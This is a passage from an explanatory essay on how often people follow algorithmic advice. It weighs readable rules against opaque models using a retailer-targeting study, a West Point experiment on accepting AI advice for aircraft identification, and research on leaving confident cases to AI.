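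The basic model also takes p as given, the same in every situation, and doesn't explain why people depart from the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend it to let adherence vary with the situation and the action. If making the plan readable raised p from 0.5 to 0.7, the two-step plan would become the better one. They criticise earlier work on simple and interpretable policies for assuming that readability leads to perfect adherence rather than just more of it. The experiments on transparent models come nowhere near supporting that assumption.

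A hospital also cannot assume that p will rise with experience. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan of a decision maker who finds out whether the machine was right only after acting. A doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy, for example, may never learn that the recommendation was correct. In some circumstances, even a perfectly rational decision maker keeps overruling a good machine indefinitely.

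### What a rule in one sentence costs

Rudin's argument that readable models needn't be less accurate doesn't hold everywhere. Where it fails, a company has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a rule people can read. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) measured this tradeoff for the problem of choosing which customers a retailer should have mailed a $10-off promotion. The data cover 176,961 households and come from December 2003, when the retailer mailed the promotion to randomly chosen households.

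Zhang required the readable policy to have at most five conditions and fit into a sentence that a sales assistant could say to a customer. The best three-condition policy found selects customers who spent heavily around Christmas but not in spring, as well as those who spent little in the previous year's holiday promotion. The opaque alternative was a deep neural network trained to choose the most profitable customers to mail.

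The sentence earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the network and 38 cents more than mailing everyone. These figures imply profits of about $3.07 per customer for the network, $2.84 for the sentence and $2.46 for mailing everyone.

Imagine that shop managers receive these recommendations and may ignore them. How much more often would they have to follow the sentence for it to earn as much as the network? The answer depends on what they do when they ignore it. If an ignored recommendation earned nothing, profit would be adherence times the profit from following, and the two would break even when

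adherence to sentence / adherence to network = 3.07 / 2.84 = 1.08

So if managers followed the network 70% of the time, they would have to follow the sentence about 76% of the time. That six-point increase seems achievable.

But a manager who ignores the advice doesn't usually earn nothing. Suppose she mails the promotion to everyone instead. What adherence then adds is only the gain over mailing everyone, which is 61 cents with the network and 38 cents with the sentence:

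adherence to sentence / adherence to network = 0.61 / 0.38 = 1.6

If managers followed the network half the time, they would now have to follow the sentence 80% of the time to do as well. If they followed the network more than 62% of the time, the sentence couldn't match its profit even if they always followed it. The second calculation is closer to most workplaces, where people who override a model use their own reasonable judgement instead. The loss is 7.5% of total profit, but more than a third of the profit the model adds over that judgement.

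Both calculations assume that managers ignore advice at random. The sentence would need less adherence to break even if managers overrode it mainly where it was wrong, and more if they overrode it mainly where it was right. The calculations also assume that managers use the same alternative when they ignore either model, and that profits from a 2003 mailing would be similar elsewhere. Zhang didn't set out to measure whether staff follow the rule, and a retailer can send mail without asking them. If the retailer did ask, managers might well dispute the sentence, since they could reasonably wonder why spending a lot in spring should count against a customer.

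The 7.5% is probably towards the high end of what readability would have cost this retailer, because Zhang's sentences are more limited than decision trees. Any of these sentences can be written as a tree with one level per condition, but many trees of that depth can't be reduced to such a sentence. For longer sentences, there are also too many possible combinations to search completely, so Zhang used a faster method that can miss the best one.

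Zhang also compared fitting a readable one-sentence rule directly to the data with training the network first and then finding a sentence that approximates it. Fitting the rule directly earned more. This is a practical point against after-the-fact explanations, because a company that is going to act on the simple rule has no reason to make it imitate a black box.

Retailers might accept the cost for reasons other than adherence. Zhang's main concern is European data-protection law, which can require companies to explain automated decisions to customers. For a company with 10 million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million a month. A $20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement averages $2 million, so the company might find it cheaper to keep the network and risk the fine.

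### Cadets and aircraft

People can fail to follow good advice or fail to reject bad advice, and a change that reduces one failure may not affect the other. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied both failures among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

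Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture.

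| Share of trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

When the AI was wrong, cadets accepted its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and AI knowledge. But the two groups were equally likely to fail to use correct advice, and both did this far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

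The second row of the table needs caution because Kahn and colleagues count any failure to switch as rejecting the advice. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. They also describe filtering for trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their percentages may be shares of all trials with AI advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the two groups should have produced about 1,560 and 524 such trials, which is close to the 1,592 and 516 in the analysis. If the trials in which the AI agreed were also sorted into the four outcomes, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

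The AI was also designed to be right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss. Someone who ignored it would have done no worse on average but, if all the trials count, would score about 50% in the second row and 0% in the first. So the large gap between the rows doesn't show that these people would have made better decisions by following the AI more.

The difference between the groups in the first row is more convincing. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. A person can switch to a wrong answer only after starting with a right one, so the cadets probably had more chances to switch to a wrong answer, yet they did so less often. This may reflect their military training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. It may also be that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, or that young people in general got more used to AI making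 things up in the three years between the surveys.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the system was described as well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. A sentence about testing gives even less information than a list of inputs, and here it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. With a real system the two would usually be related, so people who responded to the description would follow the advice more when it was more likely to be right.

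### Leaving some cases to the model

People may underuse good advice more because they overrate their own judgement than because they distrust the model. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to AI predictions, mostly for this reason. This limits how much transparency can help, since being able to read a model can reassure people about it but doesn't show them how good their own judgement is.

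People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is best to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Adherence is then not an issue in the confident cases, because no one is there to override the AI.

With a decision tree, the hospital could see which cases those are. In the invented records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, the tree was right for 90% of the patients it sent home because they were under 65 with adequate blood pressure, but for only 70% of the older patients it admitted because they lived alone. The hospital might automate the first recommendation and ask a doctor about the second. That would save doctors a lot of time, but it would also have sent home the frail 64-year-old with a blood pressure of 104 before any doctor had looked at her.
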